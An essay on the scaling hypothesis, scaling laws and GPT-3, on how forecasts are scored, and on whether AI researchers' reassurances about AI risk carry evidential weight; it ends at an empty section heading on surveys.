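# The scaling hypothesis and whether AI researchers' forecasts are evidence about AI risk

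## The scaling hypothesis and what makes a forecast evidence

In its strong form, the scaling hypothesis about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that, once researchers have a neural network design that keeps working as it grows, training ever larger networks on more data with more computing power is enough to produce ever more intelligent behaviour. The idea goes back to early work on neural networks and drew new attention in 2020, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3.

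That year the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued that GPT-3 supported the hypothesis. Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had surprised most AI researchers, and that their comments on the dangers of AI were worthless as evidence because they would say the same things whether the hypothesis was true or false. Governments and the public often ask these researchers how fast AI will advance and whether it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The value of their answers depends partly on how AI progress works and partly on what makes any forecast informative.

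### Pretraining, loss and compute

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, most of which set the strength of the connections. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, throughout large amounts of raw text. This happens before any training for a particular task. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next token in the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining now takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

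A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is its average prediction error, so a lower loss means better prediction. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of one bit, 1/4 gives two, and 1/256 gives eight. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

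Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Researchers often quote compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 24 hours, and training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

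### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Where neither data nor compute held a model back, its loss L followed the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

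Here N_c is a constant the researchers estimated from the data. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Model size and data have to grow together, because the gains shrink if only one of them grows. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

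These gains are small relative to the resources they require. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the scaling laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers train small, cheap models to predict how a very expensive one will perform. Developers still rely on such predictions. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) forecast the final loss of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model to within 0.3%, using smaller runs and three early checkpoints from the large run itself.

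A scaling law is a curve fitted to data, and it can change when someone collects better data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with data growing much more slowly. Researchers who repeated the analysis with larger models and more careful training found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues also expected their curves to flatten eventually, since loss cannot fall to zero on text that is partly unpredictable.

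### Why GPT-3 surprised people

GPT-3 had almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many parameters. It was the largest of eight models that Brown, Mann and colleagues trained for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and the smallest had 125 million parameters. The power law for compute held with little or no deviation over another two orders of magnitude. Branwen had expected the curve to bend by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters.

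The greater surprise was how GPT-3 picked up tasks. Until then, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually had to fine-tune it, that is, train it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They put worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, then added a new case and let the model continue.

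In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between each pair of letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with instructions alone, 45% with one example and about 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are unlikely to appear often in ordinary text, so the model seems to have learned the task from the examples. GPT-3 also scored 65% on analogy questions from the American college entrance exam, compared with an average of 57% for applicants. But no model in the series could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

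Nobody had designed the network to learn from examples in this way. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, the ability was mostly absent in GPT-2. Participants in a discussion recorded in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that the ability came just from a larger model and more data.

After seeing examples, the model with 13 billion parameters could add two-digit numbers about half the time, and the model with 175 billion got every sum right. The loss had fallen smoothly between the two, as the scaling law predicted, but the law didn't show when addition would become reliable. Branwen acknowledged this, writing that nobody, as far as he knew, could tell what abilities a given further drop in loss would bring. Even a forecaster who trusts the scaling law completely therefore has to guess which abilities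 will appear as the loss falls.

### The strong hypothesis and the weak one

Under the strong scaling hypothesis, as Branwen states it, developers need only invent an architecture that they can enlarge and apply to almost any kind of data. Sophisticated behaviour then appears by itself, because it is the easiest way for a large network to do well on varied and difficult data. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains.

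Branwen attributed a weaker view to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On this weak scaling hypothesis, scale matters a great deal, but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. They can then enlarge each module, so once someone has built an AI as capable as a rat, building one as capable as a human is largely a matter of size. This was an outsider's interpretation of DeepMind, although Rohin Shah, a researcher there, repeated it without objection when he summarised the essay in his *Alignment Newsletter*. Some philosophers use "weak scaling hypothesis" for the more modest claim that error falls predictably with compute. That claim is compatible with both of Branwen's versions.

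Forecasters should watch different things depending on which version is right. If progress depends on new inventions, a list of the missing ones is a reasonable guide to how far off advanced AI is. If the strong version is right, such a list is little help, and forecasters should follow figures for budgets, chips and data instead.

### What predicting text might teach a model

Branwen uses what he calls the pretraining thesis to connect scaling laws, which are about prediction error, to the scaling hypothesis, which is about intelligence. According to this thesis, people's writing depends on logic, cause and effect and knowledge of the world, so a model that predicts it well enough must acquire these too. He argues for this by following a model through training and tracking its loss in bits per character.

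At the start, the model assigns equal probability to all 256 possible values of a character, so its loss is 8 bits per character. The easiest improvement is to match the frequencies of letters and spaces, which lowers the loss to about 5 bits, though the model's output is still gibberish. The model then learns spelling, punctuation and English vocabulary. At this stage it can often complete a word from its first half, and the loss is 3 to 4 bits. The loss falls below 3 bits as the model learns which words tend to appear together. For example, a passage that mentions Jefferson may well mention Washington.

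At about 2 bits, grammar and facts start to matter. To continue a sentence about which president came after which, a model has to handle the word "after" and know the order of the presidents. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the model writes sentences that sound human but soon become inconsistent. For example, a character may be alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits and attributes the remaining gap to everything the model still gets wrong, including common sense, long chains of reasoning and other people's motives.

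Each of these later skills barely changes the average. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly for a named person changes one letter in a sentence, and Branwen estimates that a model which always chose correctly would gain less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. Shah gives the example of a sentence about someone who has six eggs and finds another fourteen. Predicting the total requires addition, but few sentences in a large body of text involve a sum, so a model has little to gain from learning addition until it has made the easier improvements. Branwen therefore concludes that gaining the last fractions of a bit requires most of what people mean by intelligence.

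A model might memorise sums instead of learning to calculate. Branwen argues that memorising is the simpler solution when there is little data, but that no table can hold every sum in an internet's worth of text, so a general procedure eventually predicts better. The GPT-3 results fit this explanation. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling.

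Branwen warns in a footnote that his numbers are inexact and only for illustration, and that he took them from watching small models that predict one character at a time. Shah's version starts at 6 bits because he assumes an alphabet of 64 characters. The human figure is also uncertain, since the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate, which Branwen cites, ranges from 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Branwen puts GPT-3's loss at about 1.73, which is in nats per token. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 0.6 bits per character, slightly better than his human figure, even though GPT-3 failed at reversing words. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but the order of the stages is clearly more trustworthy than the distances between them.

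The argument shows that a perfect predictor of text would need understanding, but, as Branwen and Shah both point out, it doesn't show that any feasible amount of training would produce that understanding. The necessary text might not exist, the model might have to be impossibly large, or its loss might stall at 2 bits while it memorized more facts. Both writers treated the scaling laws, together with large models such as GPT-3, as the evidence that mattered. The hypothesis can be checked against results since then, but those results are harder to interpret because recent gains have increasingly come from training after pretraining and from extra compute when people use a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

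### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a claim about the future that later events can settle. The most useful forecasts specify an event, a date and a probability. "AI will soon transform medicine" specifies none of these, so people could keep disagreeing about whether it came true.

One outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. An event with a 70% chance of happening still fails to happen three times in ten. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

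The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect. Suppose that a researcher makes three forecasts for the coming year:

| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a certain exam | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
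| A company releases a certain model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A robot completes a certain course | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If the researcher had given the second event 95% instead of 60%, the score would have been about 0.32, worse than answering 50% every time, because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. The rule also gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

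### What makes a statement evidence

A good score shows that a forecaster has done well in the past. The evidential weight of a particular statement is how far it should change a listener's mind. The likelihood ratio measures this weight. It is the probability of hearing the statement if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the hypothesis is false. Listeners multiply their starting odds on the hypothesis by this ratio to get their new odds.

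Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, and an expert then announces that it is safe. If the expert would say so 90% of the time about a safe system and 45% of the time about a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio for danger is 0.45/0.9, or one half. The odds drop to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. But if the expert would call the system safe 90% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1. The announcement then carries no information about whether the system is dangerous, and the listener should stay at 20%, even if the expert is sincere, brilliant and correct.

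A track record helps estimate the ratio. If a forecaster has said "yes" before 80% of the events that happened and before 20% of those that did not, a new "yes" on a similar question has a likelihood ratio of 4. A forecaster who is reliably wrong is also informative, because a listener can predict the opposite. Only statements that do not vary with the truth are useless, and Branwen alleges that researchers' comments on risk are of this kind.

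A likelihood ratio is always relative to a particular hypothesis. Branwen complains that researchers would speak the same way whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. This doesn't show that they would also speak the same way whether or not AI was going to cause a disaster, because the scaling hypothesis could be true and the resulting systems safe.

### Capability forecasts, probabilities of harm and public comment

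AI researchers make several sorts of statement about the future, and evidence about one sort does not automatically carry over to another.

Capability forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do and when. Branwen made one when he guessed that models would solve many benchmarks, including a test of common sense called WinoGrande, by the time they reached ten trillion parameters. Such forecasts often come due within a few years, so they build up a record that anyone can score.

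Some forecasts give a probability of harm, such as a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. These probabilities depend on how people build, use and control AI systems as well as on what the systems can do, so a forecaster with an excellent record of predicting benchmark results may have no special skill at estimating them. They are also very hard to score. Nobody could score them after an extinction, and if the century ends without one, a forecaster who said 5% gets a squared error of 0.0025 and one who said 1% gets 0.0001, a gap far too small to show which of them judged better.

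Researchers also comment publicly without giving numbers, for example by telling a newspaper that fears about AI are overblown. Such a comment can't be scored because it has no date or probability, although a listener can still ask how likely the researcher was to make it if the fears were overblown and if they were not. Employers, journalists and colleagues also influence what researchers say in public. Branwen begins by criticizing researchers' forecasts and ends by criticizing their public statements, but a sound argument against the statements may fail against the forecasts.

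Branwen gives researchers' comments on AI risk no weight, because he thinks they would say the same things whatever the truth was. Others give researchers' forecasts some weight, because they think people who build AI systems know things about them that outsiders don't, and that their answers partly reflect this knowledge. Still others give no weight to anyone's probability of AI catastrophe, whether it comes from a worried critic or a reassuring researcher, because nobody has a track record or an accepted theory from which to derive such a number.

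## The argument that researchers' reassurances are no evidence

Branwen calls AI researchers' comments on risk "meaningless" in the abstract of his 2020 essay and defends the verdict in a late section called "Critiquing The Critics". He has reassurances in mind: that human-level AI is far away, that recent progress is hype, that nobody needs to worry yet. He doesn't set the argument out in steps, but his reasons fit together like this:

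1. AI researchers have no coherent model of how progress happens. They can't explain why GPT-3 was possible or say which achievements should cause alarm.
2. They did not foresee GPT-3.
3. They do not learn from predictions that fail.
4. When they speak about the future, they mainly want to support the status quo, calm the public and stay respectable.
5. They would therefore make the same public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.
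6. Their comments on AI risk therefore carry no information about the risk.

Ignorance alone would not explain why researchers steadily reassure people, since researchers who knew nothing could say so. Branwen therefore also needs the claim about their motives.

### The record of dismissals

Branwen writes that from 2014 to 2016 eminent researchers routinely warned that hype might bring on an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, and that brute force could not work. They were wrong, and he knows of few who admitted it. In a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he adds that many researchers scoffed at GPT-3 when it appeared, and that half a year later researchers were explaining that they had predicted it all along. Researchers have little reason to change their views after a surprise if they remember having expected it.

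He also gives older examples from named researchers. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers should start showing intelligence any day, because they had nearly matched a low estimate of the brain's computing power. They showed none, so Gray concluded that the field was missing something fundamental. Branwen answers that nobody was trying, because the owners of supercomputers reserved them for physics and would never have let someone spend years experimenting with neural networks on them.

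Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, tells a similar story about his time as a graduate student at Berkeley. Around 1981, he and some friends heard a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and built a network themselves. It learned a toy problem, but on the first real one it ran overnight and through another day without reaching an answer. The students went back to systems that rely on hand-written knowledge. Branwen calculates that a chip from 2020 could do all of that computing in 0.8 milliseconds. An experiment that small would have failed whether or not large networks could work, so its failure told the students almost nothing about scaling.

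Branwen particularly admires the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion. Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

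He also attributed AI's long disappointment to slow computers. From 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second, because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. He reported that many veterans of the field scoffed at fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Branwen considers the forecast of a few decades vindicated so far. The deep learning boom began in 2012, when a graduate student trained an image-recognition network on two consumer graphics cards, and GPT-3 arrived in 2020.

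Moravec's earlier forecasts were less accurate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary hardware in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about twenty, and by the mid-1980s he was predicting 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the computing power required also rose a hundredfold between 1974 and the late 1990s. The early dates assumed funding that never came, so they aren't simply failures. But Branwen chose one version of a forecast that had been changing for decades, knowing what had happened in the 22 years after it. He writes that the progress of the 2010s was easy to predict "if you listened to the right people", but doesn't explain how anyone could have identified those people in 1998. Moravec's calculation was also about the price of hardware, and it provides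 no evidence about whether intelligent machines would be dangerous.

### The voice of authority and the atomic bomb

Branwen argues that reassurance has a recognisable tone, which he calls the voice of authority, and he lists fifteen marks of it. People who speak this way insist on calm and treat panic as the worst sin. They say something won't happen because it can't, and they consider only how a new idea might fail. They admit no uncertainty, offer no numbers that could turn out wrong, and dismiss lines on graphs as numerology. They worry about their image, and nobody can ask them what fact would change their mind. Branwen heard the same tone in many statements made between January and March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

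Some of these habits make a statement less informative. A speaker who can't name anything that would change their mind probably isn't following the evidence closely. But people also say true and well-founded things in a sober voice. By Branwen's own account, the tone sounds the same whether the speaker is right or wrong, so it gives a listener no reason to conclude that the speaker is wrong. Branwen himself would once have shown one of these habits. He recalls that when he first took an interest in AI, in 2004, he was highly sceptical of the case for scaling, which "smacked of numerology".

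Branwen's main historical example is Jean Harrington's 1940 *Scientific American* article *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, which told readers that they need not lose sleep over an atomic explosion. Scientists had discovered about a year earlier that uranium nuclei could split, some had since stopped talking about their work, and the public feared that a laboratory might blow up New York. Branwen notes that Britain's bomb project had already begun when the article appeared and that the bomb existed five years later.

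Harrington's reassurance rested partly on an experiment. A chain reaction continues only if the neutrons released by each splitting nucleus split at least one more on average. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had put uranium under water and found that the reaction died out. Anders Sandberg points out in a commentary, also called *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, that the French team cautioned that this might be true only for the conditions of its own experiment, while Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general. Those scientists were mistaken. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, according to notes on Harrington's article at the website Fermat's Library. The reaction can sustain itself if heavy water or very pure graphite replaces the ordinary water, or if the uranium is enriched in its rare, easily split isotope.

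Sandberg concludes more generally that showing something fails under known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions or if the result extends smoothly to new ones. The failure must also be relevant to the danger. He thinks people make the same mistake when they argue that AI will stay safe because today's systems are too unreliable to do much harm.

The article is therefore a poor example of what Branwen alleges. If the uranium in Joliot's tank had set off a growing reaction, Harrington could not have written the same piece. The reassurance depended on evidence, and it failed because people concluded too much from that evidence. Harrington was also a staff science writer, not a physicist.

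The physicists changed their views as results came in. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Leo Szilard, who had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933, asked Enrico Fermi early in 1939 to keep research on splitting uranium secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard took to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said that the possibility was remote and, when Rabi pressed him for a number, that it was about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi's estimate was more useful than his first answer, and someone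 who heard only "Nuts!" would not have learned it.

Fermi then tested his doubts. By the middle of March, he, Szilard and their colleagues had estimated that each split nucleus released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. He went on to build the first reactor. Weart also thinks the doubters were right about the bomb they then imagined, which was many tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating a large amount of the rare isotope, or using plutonium.

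The story does support Branwen in another way. By the summer of 1940 physicists in America and Britain had largely stopped publishing on the subject, so the public no longer heard from the people who knew most. Harrington's readers learned of Joliot's published experiment, but not of the secret British calculation that spring showing that a bomb was feasible. The lack of publications was more informative than the reassurance. According to the Fermat's Library notes, Soviet scientists noticed it and took it as a sign that the research had military importance.

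### Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm

Three years before Branwen's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that reassurances would sound much the same until very late. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly an AI as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky had noticed that the heads of AI laboratories usually gave the same reasons why AGI was decades away: they didn't know how to build it, getting anything to work was slow, hard work, and they saw every day how stupid their systems were.

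Yudkowsky replies that all of this will remain true until AGI is almost here. Laboratories pay their best people to do hard things, so their work will always feel hard, even though a graduate student can now do in a week what the whole field could barely manage about five years earlier. The timing of a breakthrough also depends on the people who know most, while typical researchers judge by what typical researchers know. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Other people had said flight was decades away when it was, and Yudkowsky concludes that "everything looks the same to you either way".

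This is Branwen's fifth step without the accusation about motives. Sincere researchers could give the same reassurance five years before AGI and fifty years before it, because the two situations look alike to them.

Yudkowsky also suspects that researchers say what their audience wants to hear. At one conference, most members of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered tentatively. One suggestion was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which the best systems then got 50% to 60%. Within a few months, a new method reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had been speaking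 without any model of progress, because people who know what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to say what will be impossible in two.

A single panel is weak evidence, and the Winograd forecast hadn't failed when he wrote. The panellists' hesitation also suggests that they knew the limits of their knowledge once asked a precise question, so their answers to such questions may be worth more than their general remarks.

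The essay's title comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when they began to cough. Yudkowsky thinks each person looks to the others, sees calm faces and stays calm to avoid looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no equivalent for AGI, because people will always be able to dispute what a new achievement means.

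He is harder on forecasters than Branwen is in one respect, because he thinks confident claims that AGI is near are as unfounded as claims that it is far. But he is writing about timing, and he allows that people can sometimes say useful things about what a technology will do whenever it arrives. Researchers might therefore know something about the danger even if they know nothing about when AGI will arrive.

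A forecast that never changes can still be correct. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. If breakthroughs arrive like this, a researcher who always gives the same number of years has no evidence that would improve on that number. The forecast is correct on average, but it gives no warning that a breakthrough is close.

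### How far a reassurance should move a listener

Branwen's conclusion is a claim about a likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and a researcher tells her there is nothing to worry about. If the researcher would say this 90% of the time when the danger is real and 95% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Her estimate then falls only slightly, from 20% to about 19%.

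This researcher's rare warnings are stronger evidence. The researcher warns 10% of the time if there is danger and 5% of the time if there isn't, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. That doubles the odds of danger and raises the estimate to 33%. The table compares this researcher with one who follows the evidence closely and one who says the same thing regardless.

| How the researcher behaves | Reassures if danger is real | Reassures if it is not | Listener's estimate after a reassurance | After a warning |
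|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always reassures | 90% | 95% | 19% | 33% |
| Follows the evidence | 30% | 90% | 8% | 64% |
| Same in either case | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes an extreme case, a security guard who decides that every noise is just the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it, because he would say the same thing on the night robbers came. Similarly, researchers who have always said that AI is safe can't cite the absence of a disaster as proof that their reassurances were informative.

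Taken literally, Branwen's claim is that researchers speak the same way whether or not there is danger. Their warnings would then be as worthless as their reassurances, as the bottom row of the table shows. Anyone who ignores the calm researchers on these grounds and then quotes the frightened ones must be relying on a weaker claim, that researchers reassure people almost as often when there is danger as when there is none. That claim is more plausible, and Branwen himself jokes that the voice of authority never changes its mind "until it does". If the weaker claim is right, the rare warnings are the statements to listen for.

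Agreement among researchers, whether they are reassuring or warning, adds little evidence if they copy one another. Suppose that five researchers of the kind who follow the evidence all say that there is no danger. If each of them worked it out alone, the listener can multiply her odds of danger by one third five times, which lowers her probability from 20% to about 0.1%. If four of them are repeating the first, she has heard only one independent opinion and should multiply only once, which lowers it to about 8%. Most cases lie somewhere between these, and a panel whose members just agree with each other is probably close to the second.

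A listener who learns that a reassurance was worthless should return to the estimate of AI risk she held before hearing it. If it had lowered her estimate from 20% to 8%, she should go back to 20%, and no higher. Whether the original 20% was sensible depends on arguments about AI itself, which Branwen's criticism of researchers doesn't provide.

### From scaling to danger

Researchers' reassurances may be evidence about the danger of AI even if they don't depend on whether the scaling hypothesis is true. Suppose that AI will cause a catastrophe if scaling works and the resulting systems are hard to control, but not otherwise. If these two conditions have independent chances of 50% and 40%, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Suppose also that researchers know nothing about whether scaling will work, but have learned something about control from their daily work. They reassure the public 90%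 of the time if the systems will be easy to control, and 50% of the time if they will be hard to control. Hearing a reassurance should then lower the public's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to about 14%.

The chance of a reassurance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%, whether or not scaling works, so these researchers' comments are meaningless by Branwen's test. But the researchers offer reassurance 50% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 80% of the time when it isn't, so hearing a reassurance should lower the listener's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to about 14%.

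To rule this out, Branwen needs the further premise that researchers' comments don't respond to anything else that bears on the danger. This is more plausible for some comments than for others. If a researcher says that nobody need worry because human-level AI is a century away, the reassurance depends almost entirely on how progress works, so it is very little evidence if the researcher would say it whether or not scaling worked. The claim that engineers will be able to correct dangerous behaviour as it appears depends much less on being right about scaling.

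Branwen could instead get the missing premise from his claim about motives. Researchers who speak only to keep the public calm will ignore evidence about control as well as evidence about scaling. But the argument would then depend on whether researchers do speak for that reason, and GPT-3 would no longer matter to it. His evidence about their motives is mostly his impression of their tone.

Expert reassurance can be well founded. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Sandberg mentions the 1946 report on the question by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. They based their reassurance on a calculation that could have come out the other way and that other physicists could check. Branwen's criticism does not apply to reassurance of this kind, and it gives listeners a reason to ask whether any such calculation exists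 for AI.

### Which researchers the argument covers

In his passage on the dismissals of the mid-2010s, Branwen names nobody and gives no count. He chose people who had been wrong and did not sample the field to see how many researchers were confident, unsure or silent, so his essay can't show whether the loudest critics of scaling were typical.

At least one reassuring researcher doesn't fit Branwen's description. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought alarm about superintelligent AI was premature, but he named "canaries", achievements that would tell people when to start worrying. A critic replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the canaries might come too late, because human-level AI may follow soon after them. This is a real weakness, but Etzioni had answered the question that Branwen says nobody can ask such people.

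Failing to foresee GPT-3 also doesn't distinguish calm researchers from worried ones. Branwen admits that he knows of nobody who predicted, in numbers, that its abilities would appear when they did. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher would go on record about what models with one trillion parameters or more could do. If failing to foresee GPT-3 disqualifies people from commenting on risk, it also disqualifies those who warn about it, including Branwen.

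He does think a few people had the right general picture. He credits OpenAI with forecasting that larger models would keep improving, and he names Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, among the early believers in deep learning. All three are AI researchers, so by his own account some researchers had a useful model of progress. A reader who accepts his history should give more weight to these people's forecasts than to their critics', rather than ignore the whole profession.

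Few people seem to have answered Branwen's charge in print. Shah's response in the *Alignment Newsletter* was broadly favourable. He agreed that it was "a bit shocking" how few people took scaling seriously, but he didn't discuss whether researchers' comments on risk are meaningless. He also said he knew three or four researchers who had changed what they worked on after changing their minds about the scaling hypothesis, so at least a few had learned from the surprise.

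## The case that researchers' forecasts deserve some weight

Branwen judged researchers by their public statements, which mostly didn't include numbers. The case for listening to researchers rests mainly on numerical forecasts that thousands of them have given privately in surveys. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, first surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016 and has repeated the survey three times. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) write that researchers are in a good position to make "educated guesses" because they are familiar with the technology and its past. They add that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect progress.

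The claim that researchers' forecasts deserve some weight means that a forecast's likelihood ratio differs from 1, though not necessarily by much. Someone who accepts it would weigh the forecast alongside trends, economic models and the history of similar events.

### Knowledge, averaging and privacy

People who train neural networks know things that outsiders learn late or never, such as which experiments failed and which safety methods stopped working on larger models. This knowledge can be relevant to AI risk even if the researchers are wrong about scaling. Researchers also remember how fast their own areas have moved. In the 2023 survey, 60% said progress was faster in the second half of their time in their area, and 17% said it was faster in the first half.

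AI researchers seem to take hardware into account when they think about what drives progress. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking researchers how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. The researchers thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or the improvement in algorithms would have slowed it least. Answers varied widely, though, and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question.

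Individual researchers can be badly wrong while their average is fairly accurate. Suppose that 100 researchers guess the year of some milestone, that a typical error is 20 years, and that errors in both directions are equally likely. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 20/√100, or 2 years. But researchers read the same papers and share the same enthusiasms, so their errors probably overlap. If σ is the typical individual error, N the number of researchers and ρ the correlation between any two errors, the typical error of the average is:

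σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the combined forecast of 100 researchers is typically off by about 10 years, and adding thousands more barely reduces that error. A very large survey therefore measures the profession's opinion precisely, but its forecast may be no more accurate than a smaller survey's.

Averaging has another advantage, even when the forecasts aren't independent. If one researcher gives 20% to an event, another gives 60%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Their average forecast, 40%, has a squared error of 0.36. The squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the average of the individual squared errors, and the gap grows as the forecasts diverge. So although disagreement among researchers shows that many of them are wrong, it doesn't make their combined forecast worthless.

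Researchers also face less pressure when they answer privately than when they comment in public. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes how the field gained a reputation for overpromising before the AI winters and afterwards preferred rigorous results to predictions. Academics are still somewhat more cautious about the future. Yet when asked, some say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, though they otherwise seem to live as before. Direct questions can evidently bring out beliefs that researchers would not volunteer. AI Impacts releases its data without names, so respondents have less need to protect their reputations.

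### How the surveys work

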